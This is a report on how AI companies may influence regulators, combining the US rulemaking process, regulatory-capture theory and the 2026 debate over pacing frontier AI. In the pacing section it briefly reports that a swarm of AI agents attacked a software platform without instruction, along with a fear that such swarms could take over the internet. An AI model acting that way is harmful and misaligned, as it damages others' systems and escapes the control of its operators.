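# Industry influence over AI regulators: closed networks and competing interest groups compared

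## What an AI oversight body would do and where influence can enter

An AI oversight body is a public agency, or a private body that a public agency supervises, with authority to set or enforce rules for advanced AI. The European Union has one, the AI Office. The United States does not, and at the end of 2026 Congress and the White House are arguing over whether to create one. The companies it would oversee have joined the argument by drafting bills, commenting on proposals, hiring lobbyists and phoning the president.

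Political scientists and economists disagree about where such involvement leads. In the closed-network model, a small, stable set of firms, officials and legislators controls a policy and keeps others out. In the competing-groups model, many groups with opposing interests compete and none stays in control for long. In the conditional model, the result depends on the kind of issue, how much publicity it gets or the agency's design. "Model" on its own means one of these accounts, and a system such as Claude or Gemini is always called an "AI model". Influence means any change in a policy that a group's actions cause, whether good or bad for the public.

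### The life of one rule

A regulatory agency uses powers granted by a legislature to write detailed rules for a field and make firms follow them. The US car-safety agency, for example, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. Legislatures delegate this work mostly because agencies have technical staff. A valid agency rule binds a company just as a statute does.

Suppose Congress created such an agency for AI, and the agency wanted to require developers to hand over each new high-capability AI model for safety tests sixty days before release. To adopt this hypothetical rule, the agency would follow the actual federal rulemaking process, which is described in the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026).

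An AI oversight agency would begin with a statute in which Congress settles which AI models the agency may test, whether it can block a release, and whether state laws on the subject survive. The more precise the statute, the less the agency's staff can decide for themselves, so a company has good reason to offer Congress its own draft early. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a recent case in which Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers. The bill would have preempted, or displaced, state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. It would also have let companies pay the evaluators who check their AI models. Someone leaked the draft, critics objected, and Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it.

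The president nominates the agency's head, and the Senate confirms the nominee. Companies can suggest names, and opponents can supply senators with hostile questions. Until recently, Congress could protect the heads of some agencies from dismissal on political grounds. The Supreme Court ended that by six votes to three in June 2026 (Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). A decision on the same day preserved the independence of the Federal Reserve's leadership (Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence*). A company that can persuade the president may therefore have less need to persuade the agency. Presidential control can also hurt a company. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lasted four days as director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation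 (CAISI), the small federal office that tests AI models. White House officials were uneasy about Burns's ties to Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, although Burns had given up Anthropic equity to take the job.

The agency's staff now draft the rule. They may ask for early comments, or invite interested groups to negotiate a text that the agency can adopt as its proposal (Federal Register, *The Rulemaking Process*, 2013). If the rule is "significant", the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews it before the public sees it. One test of significance is whether the rule is likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million (Harvard EELP, *Regulatory Process Summary*, 2025). OIRA checks the costs and benefits, collects other agencies' views and makes sure the rule fits the president's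 preferences.

Outsiders see little of this stage. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 shows what can happen in it, although an order is not a rule and needs no public comment. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a new AI model before its release. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) says some industry officials pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30. The change looks like successful lobbying, but Trump may have wanted a shorter period anyway. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that he had already called off the May signing because he was worried about competition from China.

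The next step is notice and comment, in which the agency publishes its proposal, takes written comments from anyone, usually for 30 to 90 days, and must consider them. A useful comment on AI testing takes technical staff and time. Firms have reason to comment even on voluntary guidance. *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary on Mondaq, urged companies to comment on a non-binding draft about data centers because earlier drafts from the same agency ended up as contract requirements. The law exempts guidance documents, government contracts, and military and foreign-affairs functions from notice and comment, so critics may get fewer chances to comment on AI testing the more an administration treats it as a matter of national security.

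After that, the agency publishes the final rule with its reasons and its answers to the comments, and firms normally have at least 30 days before it takes effect. A group that lost the argument over the draft can still turn to OIRA, which reviews significant rules a second time, or to Congress, which can overturn the rule by a fast-track vote. Members of Congress can also ask OIRA for a meeting.

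If the rule survives, officials must supervise developers day to day by choosing tests, running them and interpreting the results. Companies can gain influence at this stage through their expertise. Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, worked with CAISI on 600 chemistry questions that measure how much a model would help a novice with procedures that could be used for good or harm. The government chose chemistry, and Scale leaves policy decisions to the government, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Even so, Scale has helped decide what counts as a dangerous answer, and it would be glad to build more such tests.

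Enforcement officials have considerable discretion over which breaches to pursue and when to settle. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a chip export case in which Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-center company and a large customer of the chipmaker Nvidia, for suspected smuggling. Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. The sequence alone does not show whether Nvidia influenced the case, since a transfer to prosecutors can bury a case or escalate it.

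A developer that dislikes the rule can also sue. Courts may strike a rule down if the agency acted arbitrarily, went beyond its statute, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. Critics can sue too, to force an agency to take action it has unlawfully delayed. The Supreme Court has already limited agencies' power to regulate under unclear statutes, as Accounting Today's *Supreme Court expands president's power to fire officials* notes. A lobbyist who gets a vague phrase into the statute may therefore help a developer challenge the rule in court years later.

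Congress can block the rule more quietly through the budget, by forbidding the agency to spend money on enforcing it. The sixty-day requirement would stay on the books, but the agency couldn't pay anyone to run the tests. Repealing the rule takes either a new statute or a second round of notice and comment, in which every group can try again to influence the result.

### Influence and capture

Regulatory capture is a kind of influence in which a regulated industry turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To show capture, one has to show that the industry's actions changed the policy and that the change served the industry at the public's expense, neither of which follows from a company liking a rule.

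In June 2026 OpenAI called for a binding national framework, with mandatory testing of the most powerful AI models before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* attributed this to both real concern about safety and business interest, since compulsory reviews would favor large, well-funded companies. If Congress passed the sixty-day rule and OpenAI applauded, Congress might have acted because of voters or a cyberattack, in which case OpenAI had no influence. Or OpenAI might have persuaded Congress, and the tests might go on to catch dangerous AI models, in which case its influence would have benefited the public. If OpenAI persuaded Congress but the tests caught nothing and merely cost enough to keep small rivals out, that would be capture. OpenAI would applaud in all three cases,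 so telling them apart would require comparing drafts from before and after the lobbying, and looking at what the tests find and who bears their cost.

A company may complain in public about a rule it has already weakened in private, so its complaints don't rule out regulatory capture. Capture is also hard to identify because people disagree about what the public interest is. An official who worries about bioweapons and a civil rights lawyer who worries about surveillance could reach opposite conclusions about the same testing program.

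### Who stands to gain and lose

The sixty-day rule could delay releases by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, and expose their trade secrets. The agency could also block a product if it had the power. But national rules could benefit these companies too. California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and Illinois will soon require them to hire independent auditors. A single federal law that replaced these state requirements could reduce their compliance work. Industry leaders disagree about national oversight, however. When Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a self-regulatory organization modeled on the one for US stockbrokers, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator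 was a mistake.

Suppliers mainly sell developers chips and cloud computing. A testing rule matters to Nvidia mainly if the rule slows its customers' spending, whereas export controls limit which customers Nvidia can sell to. Lau and colleagues report that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell one of its advanced chips to approved Chinese customers, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

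Some developers publish AI models for anyone to download and run. Because they cannot recall the copies afterwards, testing before release matters more to the public, but it is also a greater threat to these developers. The fixed cost of testing is also hard to bear for a firm that gives its product away. The Decoder pointed out that compulsory review could shut cheap Chinese AI models out of the American market, which their American competitors would be unlikely to oppose.

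Investors' interests depend on what they own. A shareholder in a leading developer may welcome an expensive test that a backer of start-ups would oppose. Investors have also had direct access to policy. The venture capitalists David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan held senior White House AI posts until earlier in 2026. These categories overlap, since other large technology companies are among Anthropic's biggest investors, suppliers and customers.

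Businesses that use AI want trustworthy products and predictable release dates. A credible government test would reduce the checking they have to do themselves, but TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review* warned that a review period could disrupt release schedules.

Critics are the organized groups that press for stricter or different rules, including safety and civil rights groups, unions and some rival firms. They want quite different things. A new group, Irreplaceable, is campaigning to halt all frontier development, while the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports compulsory audits, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects that the administration's focus on national security overshadows consumer protection, privacy and civil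 rights. Many critics could be worse off under a weak federal law that overrode state laws than under no federal law.

### Where oversight stands in December 2026

The closest thing the US has to an AI oversight body is CAISI, which began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in 2025, then the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026. This report uses the older, better-known abbreviation for both names.

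CAISI tests AI models by agreement with their developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, joining OpenAI and Anthropic, which had signed in 2024. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. This access is substantial, but the center cannot demand it or stop a release. Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), also rules out using its voluntary testing scheme to create a compulsory license or approval.

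The center also has conflicting duties. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, besides testing, it acts as industry's "primary point of contact" in government and works against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) concludes that its evaluations are not independent of industry influence. The mandate gives grounds for suspicion but cannot show that any particular test was too lenient, and outsiders now find that harder to check. An Associated Press investigation, published by La Nación as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, found that the center had stopped publishing its research and had no permanent head. It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Former officials told the AP that the White House had asked the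 center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Developers can also use their influence in favor of a stronger tester. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

The United States has no dedicated AI regulator. Ramzanali and Lenhart, who want one, trace its absence to the 1970s, when both parties began deregulating industries and Congress started passing narrow privacy laws, often in response to individual scandals. The Federal Trade Commission, a general consumer-protection agency, filled the gap. A more immediate reason is that a binding AI regime would require legislation, and the Republicans who ran Congress for the past two years mostly preferred to support innovation.

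In the meantime, the executive branch is negotiating privately with AI companies, which gives critics no comment period and leaves courts little to review. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest AI models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal talks. In September the heads of the leading developers and of Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with Trump. The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A White House task force is also considering how the government could verify companies' safety claims for itself, its vice chair said in MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

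The November 2026 midterm elections change part of this. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so from January they will choose committee chairs, issue subpoenas and write spending bills. They will not choose agency heads, and they lack the 60 votes that most Senate bills need. They also lack the two-thirds in each house needed to override a veto by Trump, who has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Democrats have not agreed on whether federal law should displace state law, and some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against a special House AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions. Nvidia, which faces hearings over its chip sales, is already looking for Democratic lobbyists.

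## The view that a closed network controls the regulator

People who hold the closed-network view would expect Nvidia to look for Democratic lobbyists as soon as the Democrats won Congress, and almost nobody to hire lobbyists for the households that use AI products. The economist Mancur Olson explained this difference in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and most later versions of the view build on his explanation.

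Suppose a hypothetical rule would raise six firms' prices and bring them $6 billion a year in extra profit, paid for by 130 million households. Each firm would gain about $1 billion a year, and each household would lose about $46. Counting only the first year's gain, a firm could sensibly spend up to $10 million to raise the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point. A household would spend more than $46 worth of time reading the proposal, and its letter to Congress would make almost no difference.

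If each household gave a dollar, they could pay for a $130 million campaign. But a household that gives nothing gets the same lower prices, so each has a reason to let the others pay. Economists call this free riding. The six firms face a much milder form of it. One of them could pay for a $50 million campaign alone and still come out $950 million ahead in the first year, and it would know which of the other five had refused to help. Olson concluded that small groups with large individual stakes organize fairly easily, while large groups with small stakes mostly fail to, unless they can compel people to join or offer members something that outsiders can't get, such as cheap insurance.

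Nothing here depends on corrupt officials or foolish voters. The households are right not to bother.

### What industries ask of the state

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, turned Olson's point into a theory of regulation. According to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the university's Stigler Center, Stigler's expectation that producers will out-organize their customers came from Olson. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". He allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, and thought the same theory could explain them. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although readers have identified the article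 with that idea ever since.

Stigler listed four things that an industry may want from a government: money, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes or help for complementary products, and fixed prices. For example, butter producers want the state to suppress margarine, and airlines want it to subsidize airports. Firms in a protected industry may still want the state to fix prices, because otherwise they will undercut one another.

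Cash subsidies are often a poor favor for an industry to seek. If the government pays every oil refiner a subsidy, new refiners will open to collect it, and the old ones will receive a shrinking share. Stigler used this to explain why the American oil industry had obtained import quotas, which cost the country $5 billion a year or more. The industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive, but the refiners would have had to share it with newcomers. Stigler therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. By the same reasoning, the most valuable favor an AI developer could get from a regulator might be a barrier to new developers.

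Elections give politicians reasons to supply these favors. Unlike a shopper, who chooses one product at a time, a voter chooses a representative who will decide hundreds of questions, most of which the voter knows little about. A representative who refuses favors to ten large industries faces ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody else, while most of the public won't notice the small gain from each refusal. Parties also need money and workers between elections, which an industry can provide.

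Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so Stigler predicted stricter limits in states where the average rail journey was short, and looser limits where many farmers owned trucks and where good roads could bear the weight. All three predictions held for four-wheel trucks, and together the factors accounted for about half of the variation among the 48 states. The railroads' influence was easy to see in Texas and Louisiana, where a truck that served only one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000.

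The trucking study supports the idea that organized interests shape rules, but farmers prevailed over the railroads in states with enough farm trucks, and the condition of the roads is also a public-interest reason for a weight limit. Stigler's other main test, of when states began to license eleven occupations, gave weaker support. Larger and more urban occupations tended to be licensed earlier, but more than half of the estimates were too uncertain to support a conclusion, and Stigler admitted that the results were not robust.

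### Why the firms do not get everything

Regulated prices often stay below what a monopolist would charge, which is hard to explain if the industry has acquired its regulator. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, offered an explanation in "Toward a More General Theory of Regulation" (1976). In his model, the regulator wants political support, which both the industry and its customers can give or withhold.

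Call this support M(p, π), where p is the price that customers pay and π is the industry's profit. Support falls as the price rises, so M_p, the change in support for each extra dollar of price, is negative. Support rises with profit, because firms reward the people who help them, so M_π is positive. Profit itself depends on the price. The regulator raises the price until one more small increase would lose as much support among customers as it gains from the industry:

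M_p + M_π·π′(p) = 0

Here π′(p) is the extra profit from a small price increase. Rearranging gives π′(p) = −M_p/M_π. The right-hand side is positive, so profit is still rising at the price the regulator chooses. A monopolist keeps raising the price until profit stops rising, which is where π′(p) = 0. The regulator therefore sets a price below the monopoly price.

A hypothetical example shows how far below the monopoly price the regulator would stop. Suppose customers buy 100 − p units when the price is p dollars, and each unit costs $20 to make. Competition would push the price down to $20 and leave no profit beyond a normal return. A monopolist would charge $60 and earn $1,600. Suppose also that the regulator loses 40 units of support for each dollar on the price and gains one unit for each dollar of profit. Raising the price from $20 to $21 brings the firms $79, so the regulator gains 79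 units of support and loses 40. Raising it from $59 to $60 brings the firms only $1, so the regulator gains one unit and loses 40. The regulator's support is highest at a price of $40, where the firms earn $1,200, or three-quarters of the monopoly profit, with half of the monopoly markup.

The result is partial capture, and its degree depends on how strongly customers react. If the customers in the example reacted twice as strongly, the regulator would set the competitive price of $20. If they didn't react at all, it would set $60, so full capture is a special case of Peltzman's theory. Peltzman also expected regulators to favour producers more in a slump and customers more in a boom.

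The equation is hard to test because nobody can observe M directly, and a researcher who sees a high price can always infer afterwards that the industry's support mattered a lot. To make a real prediction, the researcher has to measure how well each side has organized before looking at the rule. For an AI agency, p could stand for the amount of risk the agency lets developers impose on the public instead of a price. The same reasoning would then predict that the regulator restrains developers somewhat, but much less than the public would choose if it were paying attention.

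### The iron triangle and the aging agency

Political scientists had described something similar before the economists modeled it mathematically. In *The Political Process* (1955), J. Leiper Freeman studied the dealings between the Bureau of Indian Affairs, congressional committees and outside groups, and argued that small subsystems of this kind decide much of American policy. Douglass Cater, a journalist, called them "subgovernments" in *Power in Washington* (1964).

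Cater's example was sugar. Federal law divided the American sugar market into quotas for domestic growers and foreign countries. The chairman of the House Agriculture Committee worked out the quotas, a long-serving civil servant in the Department of Agriculture supplied the expertise, and representatives of the growers, refiners and foreign producers advised them both. Later writers called an arrangement like this an iron triangle, meaning an agency, the legislative committees over it and the industry it regulates. Each pair has something to trade:

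- The industry gives committee members campaign money and helps them win votes in districts where it employs people. The members write it a favorable law and press the agency on its behalf.
- The committee gives the agency its budget and legal powers. In return the agency looks after the members' constituents and sends the committee the analysis it needs.
- The agency gives the industry workable rules and protection from rivals. The industry testifies in favor of the agency's budget, supplies data that the agency could not collect alone, and may later hire its officials.

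If an agency breaks with the arrangement and suddenly enforces its rules harshly, the industry complains to the committee, which can cut the agency's budget. Consumers rarely join the network, because they have little to offer the agency, the industry or the committee, and the subject is usually dull. Hugh Heclo objected in 1978 that this view left out the many outsiders who had joined policy debates by then.

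Theodore Lowi put much of the blame on Congress. In *The End of Liberalism* (1969), he argued that when legislators give an agency broad powers without clear standards for using them, the agency has to bargain over what the law means, and it bargains with whichever groups have organized. An AI statute that required an agency to prevent "unreasonable risk" but set no further standards would be an example. Lowi wanted Congress to write clearer laws.

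Marver Bernstein's *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) describes how agencies change over a life cycle. A long public campaign, often after scandals, produces a statute. The new agency is keen but inexperienced, and the industry fights it in court. Then the campaigners stop campaigning, legislators lose interest, and only the firms still talk to the agency. It starts to see its job as keeping the industry healthy. In old age it mostly protects existing firms and its own procedures, until a crisis forces a change.

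Bernstein and Stigler disagree about when industry influence begins, which matters for AI. In Bernstein's account, an agency starts out on the public's side and drifts toward the industry, so a few years of strict enforcement at the start would be a poor guide to the next twenty. In Stigler's, the industry's influence begins with the statute, so the original bill is where to look for it.

### The Civil Aeronautics Board

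The Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) fits Stigler's version unusually well. Congress created it in 1938 to decide which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. The established airlines had lobbied for the law, and sixteen of them received permanent licenses because they were already flying. By 1971, when Stigler wrote, the board had not let any new trunk airline (a major long-distance carrier) start up, and mergers had reduced the original number.

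The airline case includes all four of Stigler's requests. The airlines controlled entry through the board, which also set their fares. They supported federal subsidies for airports. Through 1968 they collected $1.5 billion in "air mail" subsidies, even on flights that carried no mail. The case offers little evidence of the young agency Bernstein describes, which is eager to fight the industry in court.

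Travelers paid for the board's protection of airlines through higher fares. Airlines that flew only within California or Texas were outside the board's control, and they charged roughly half as much as the regulated airlines for trips of similar length. Yet the regulated airlines did not grow especially rich, because much of the extra money went to higher costs. They could not compete on fares, so they competed on service, with more flights, emptier planes and better meals, and their unions won good wages.

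In the 1970s the network lost control. Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings on the board in 1975 through a subcommittee of the Judiciary Committee, which did not usually handle aviation. Presidents Ford and Carter both backed reform. Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to run the board in 1977, and Kahn began loosening its rules. Most large airlines opposed deregulation at first, but Congress passed it in 1978, and the board closed at the end of 1984.

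This was a problem for capture theorists, whose theory had not predicted it or the federal government's opening of trucking and telecommunications to competition at about the same time. In "The Economic Theory of Regulation after a Decade of Deregulation" (1989), reprinted in his collection *Political Participation and Government Regulation* (1998), Peltzman replied that firms defend regulation only while they profit from it. He argued that as rising costs reduce the protected profit, firms have less reason to defend the regulation, while the gap between what customers pay and what they could pay widens. Eventually a politician gains more support by ending the regulation than by defending it.

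Peltzman's explanation fits the airlines reasonably well. It doesn't fit trucking, as Peltzman recognized, because truckers and their union still had a great deal to lose when Congress opened their industry to competition in 1980. The explanation also came after the event, and it gives little credit to the hearings or to Kahn, who worked to dismantle the supposedly captured agency he headed, when capture would have led him to protect it. Even so, the closed network controlled airline regulation for about forty years. Similar control over AI regulation for that long would be a serious problem even if it ended as it did for the airlines.

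### Looking for capture in AI policy

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, an early attempt to map industry influence on American AI policy. Agenda-setting, or getting officials to work on some problems and neglect others, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, academic capture, in which companies influence the research that policymakers rely on, in 10, and information management in nine. Officials' deference to people in the industry because of their status came up in seven, as did influence over the media.

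Most of these channels shape what officials know and believe, whereas the iron triangle depends largely on money, votes and jobs. This makes the closed-network model more plausible for AI in one way, since a company can influence an official who has never taken anything from it. But the numbers show only how many interviews raised each channel, not how often companies use it or how well it works, and 17 people who study AI policy may share the same suspicions.

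In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) list 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to sponsoring conferences. They searched 100 news articles for these mechanisms and found 249 instances. The most common mechanisms involved controlling the public narrative, for example by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and evading or stretching existing laws, such as those on privacy and copyright.

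The results differed sharply between the two sets of articles in the sample, which were selected in different ways. Twenty-five articles came from a collection of stories about capture that Birhane and colleagues had deliberately assembled and shared in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU's AI Act, which the researchers filtered by headline words such as "regulation", "OpenAI" and "CEO". They found lobbying in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The revolving door, in which people move between public office and the companies, appeared in 24% of the forum articles and 5% of the Reuters ones.

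The coding required a lot of judgment. Two researchers read each article separately. They picked exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles, overlapped partly on 44 and had no mechanism in common for the remaining 35. They then discussed their disagreements and dropped any instance they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to build categories, but the initial disagreement suggests that another pair of readers could have reached a different total.

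News coding shows the variety of tactics and the arguments that go with them well, but it cannot measure how much capture there is, and Birhane and colleagues do not claim that it does. Newspapers may never learn of a successful private meeting, though they will probably report a lobbying effort that fails publicly. Articles about lobbying also rarely establish that it changed a rule. Some of the 27 categories, such as hyping a technology or ignoring copyright law, are not capture in themselves. The average number of mechanisms per Reuters article rose from about two in the earlier periods to about three in early 2025, which could mean that there was more capture or that more reporters were looking for it.

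### Weak rules, and rules that keep rivals out

The experts in Wei and colleagues' study worried most about an absence of AI regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasizes some goals at the expense of others. The first two are what most people mean when they accuse an industry of capturing its regulator. Stigler's main worry was nearly the opposite, a strict rule that the industry likes because newcomers cannot satisfy it. A company could pursue both kinds of capture at once by asking for a test that it will easily pass but that smaller companies cannot afford.

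The cost of a safety rule can reduce competition without anyone intending it. If an audit costs $20 million, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of that revenue on it, while a start-up with $40 million in revenue spends half. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two actual examples from Peltzman's later, softer restatement of the theory. Large drug companies can bear the cost of proving to the Food and Drug Administration that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their administrative costs drove many smaller banks out of business. Both sets of rules may still be worth having, and Peltzman accepts that a rule can reduce competition and still do good on balance.

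This argument became central to American AI politics in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for developers to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that AI had started to speed up its own development and that safety work could not keep up. He also pointed out that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the software platform Hugging Face that summer without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the entire internet.

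The essay proposes three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately, whatever its rivals did. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards together voluntarily while legislators worked on a law, and was not asking for a halt to training, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

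The second step conflicts with antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to agree on how much to produce or how quickly to improve their products. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination would need government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes the proposal as a request for an antitrust waiver, and reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of it within hours. From Stigler's point of view this looks terrible, because the leaders of an industry were asking the state for permission to agree on how fast to compete.

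David Sacks said so the next day, in a post that Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026) quotes at length. Sacks had left his job as White House AI czar but still chaired the president's council of science advisers. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) recorded that he had already accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025. In the new post, he argued that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier and could slow down whenever they liked. In his view they didn't need an exemption from antitrust law to do that, and an exemption would let them operate as a cartel. He also accused them of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability (a company's legal responsibility for harm its product does), and of wanting evaluators with ties to Anthropic to police competitors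 that had not even reached the frontier. If the two companies would not slow down without getting the rules they wanted, he concluded, the whole thing was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

People who were not Trump's allies shared the suspicion. In the liberal *Washington Monthly*, *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing makes AI more dangerous, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argued that heavy rules would stifle new companies, and that freely downloadable AI models might be the greatest long-term threat to companies like Anthropic.

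Another critic, Erick Erickson, compared pacing to the CAB's regulation of airlines in a Townhall column. He argued that a large company easily absorbs the fixed cost of an audit, whereas liability grows with the harm a product can do and so would cost Anthropic more. (Erickson disclosed that Anthropic's own Claude had written nearly all of the column.) The comparison holds only in part. A new airline had to persuade the CAB that the public needed another airline, which gave existing carriers a chance to argue that it didn't. Safety rules were separate. The CAB wrote them too at first, but Congress gave that power to a new aviation agency in 1958, and safety regulation outlived the CAB. An AI agency could likewise test whether a system is dangerous without asking whether the country needs another developer. The cost of the test could still keep developers out, but the agency would not have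 the CAB's power to turn away a safe and well-funded newcomer because the market had enough firms.

Amodei answered several of the charges on November 30. Amodei argued that self-regulation is not enough because one company that refuses to cooperate could endanger everybody. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) therefore outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies, and regulators could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Lawfare, a legal-affairs site, noted that Amodei's earlier writing also asked for lighter treatment of smaller companies.

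Amodei said that a company that complied with the new law would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness, rejecting the protection that Sacks had accused the companies of wanting. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, along with another in which Amodei says that federal law should mainly set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. Anthropic's leaked draft bill, by contrast, would broadly preempt state laws.

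Anthropic also did part of what Sacks had told it to do. It postponed the main training of its next AI model by at least six weeks, although Amodei called this and other voluntary measures experiments, not permanent commitments. According to Erickson's column, the best closed AI models were about four months ahead of Meta's downloadable ones. If that is right and Meta did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up roughly a third of the lead. A company that only wanted protection from rivals would be unlikely to start by giving up that much of its lead.

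The law exempts smaller companies, which answers the simplest version of the barrier argument, that the rules keep out start-ups. The exemption does less for a company just below the frontier that wants to reach it, since that company would take on the full cost of the rules just as it became a serious competitor. Amodei's pacing rule would also let a qualified agency set capability thresholds beyond which a developer could not train or release an AI model without matching improvements in safety. Developers would have a strong interest in where those thresholds fell. Followers could catch up if the thresholds bound only the leaders, but thresholds that bound everyone near the frontier could preserve the existing ranking and spare the leaders some of the cost of racing.

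Stigler's own evidence partly conflicts with the prediction that the largest companies would win this argument. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, compared with 3.8% for the largest. Stigler thought small firms generally have more influence in politics than in the market, because political influence depends on votes and sympathy as well as sales. AI start-ups might therefore do better in Congress than their revenue would suggest.

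Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about liability and about leaving states free to regulate frontier AI, but has a different worry, that developers could probably satisfy a legal requirement for risk reports without revealing much. Mowshowitz also doubts that the tests and audits would be effective. Such a law would add paperwork for new competitors while doing very little to restrain anyone.

Albergotti, who had spent years judging corporate claims, thought in 2025 that Amodei and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark meant what they said about safety. That seems right, but both sides of the dispute tend to overestimate how much it settles. In Stigler's theory, a rule can protect existing firms whatever its proponents' motives. A cynical motive also wouldn't prove that the rule was bad for the public.

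### What the view predicts for an AI agency

If the closed-network model is right, frontier developers will care more about who has to pass the agency's tests than about subsidies, and they will offer Congress help with that part of the statute. They will ask for requirements they already meet. Their existing AI models will get easy terms when the rules take effect, as the sixteen airlines did in 1938, while a new competitor will have to meet the full requirements from its first release.

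In Peltzman's version, the agency will also sometimes rule against the companies. After an alarming incident, when voters are paying attention, it may tighten its tests or block a release. When attention falls, it should relax some of these restrictions through technical decisions that few outsiders follow. The committees that oversee the agency should attract members whose districts depend on data centers or chip plants, and the companies should come to defend the agency's budget reliably.

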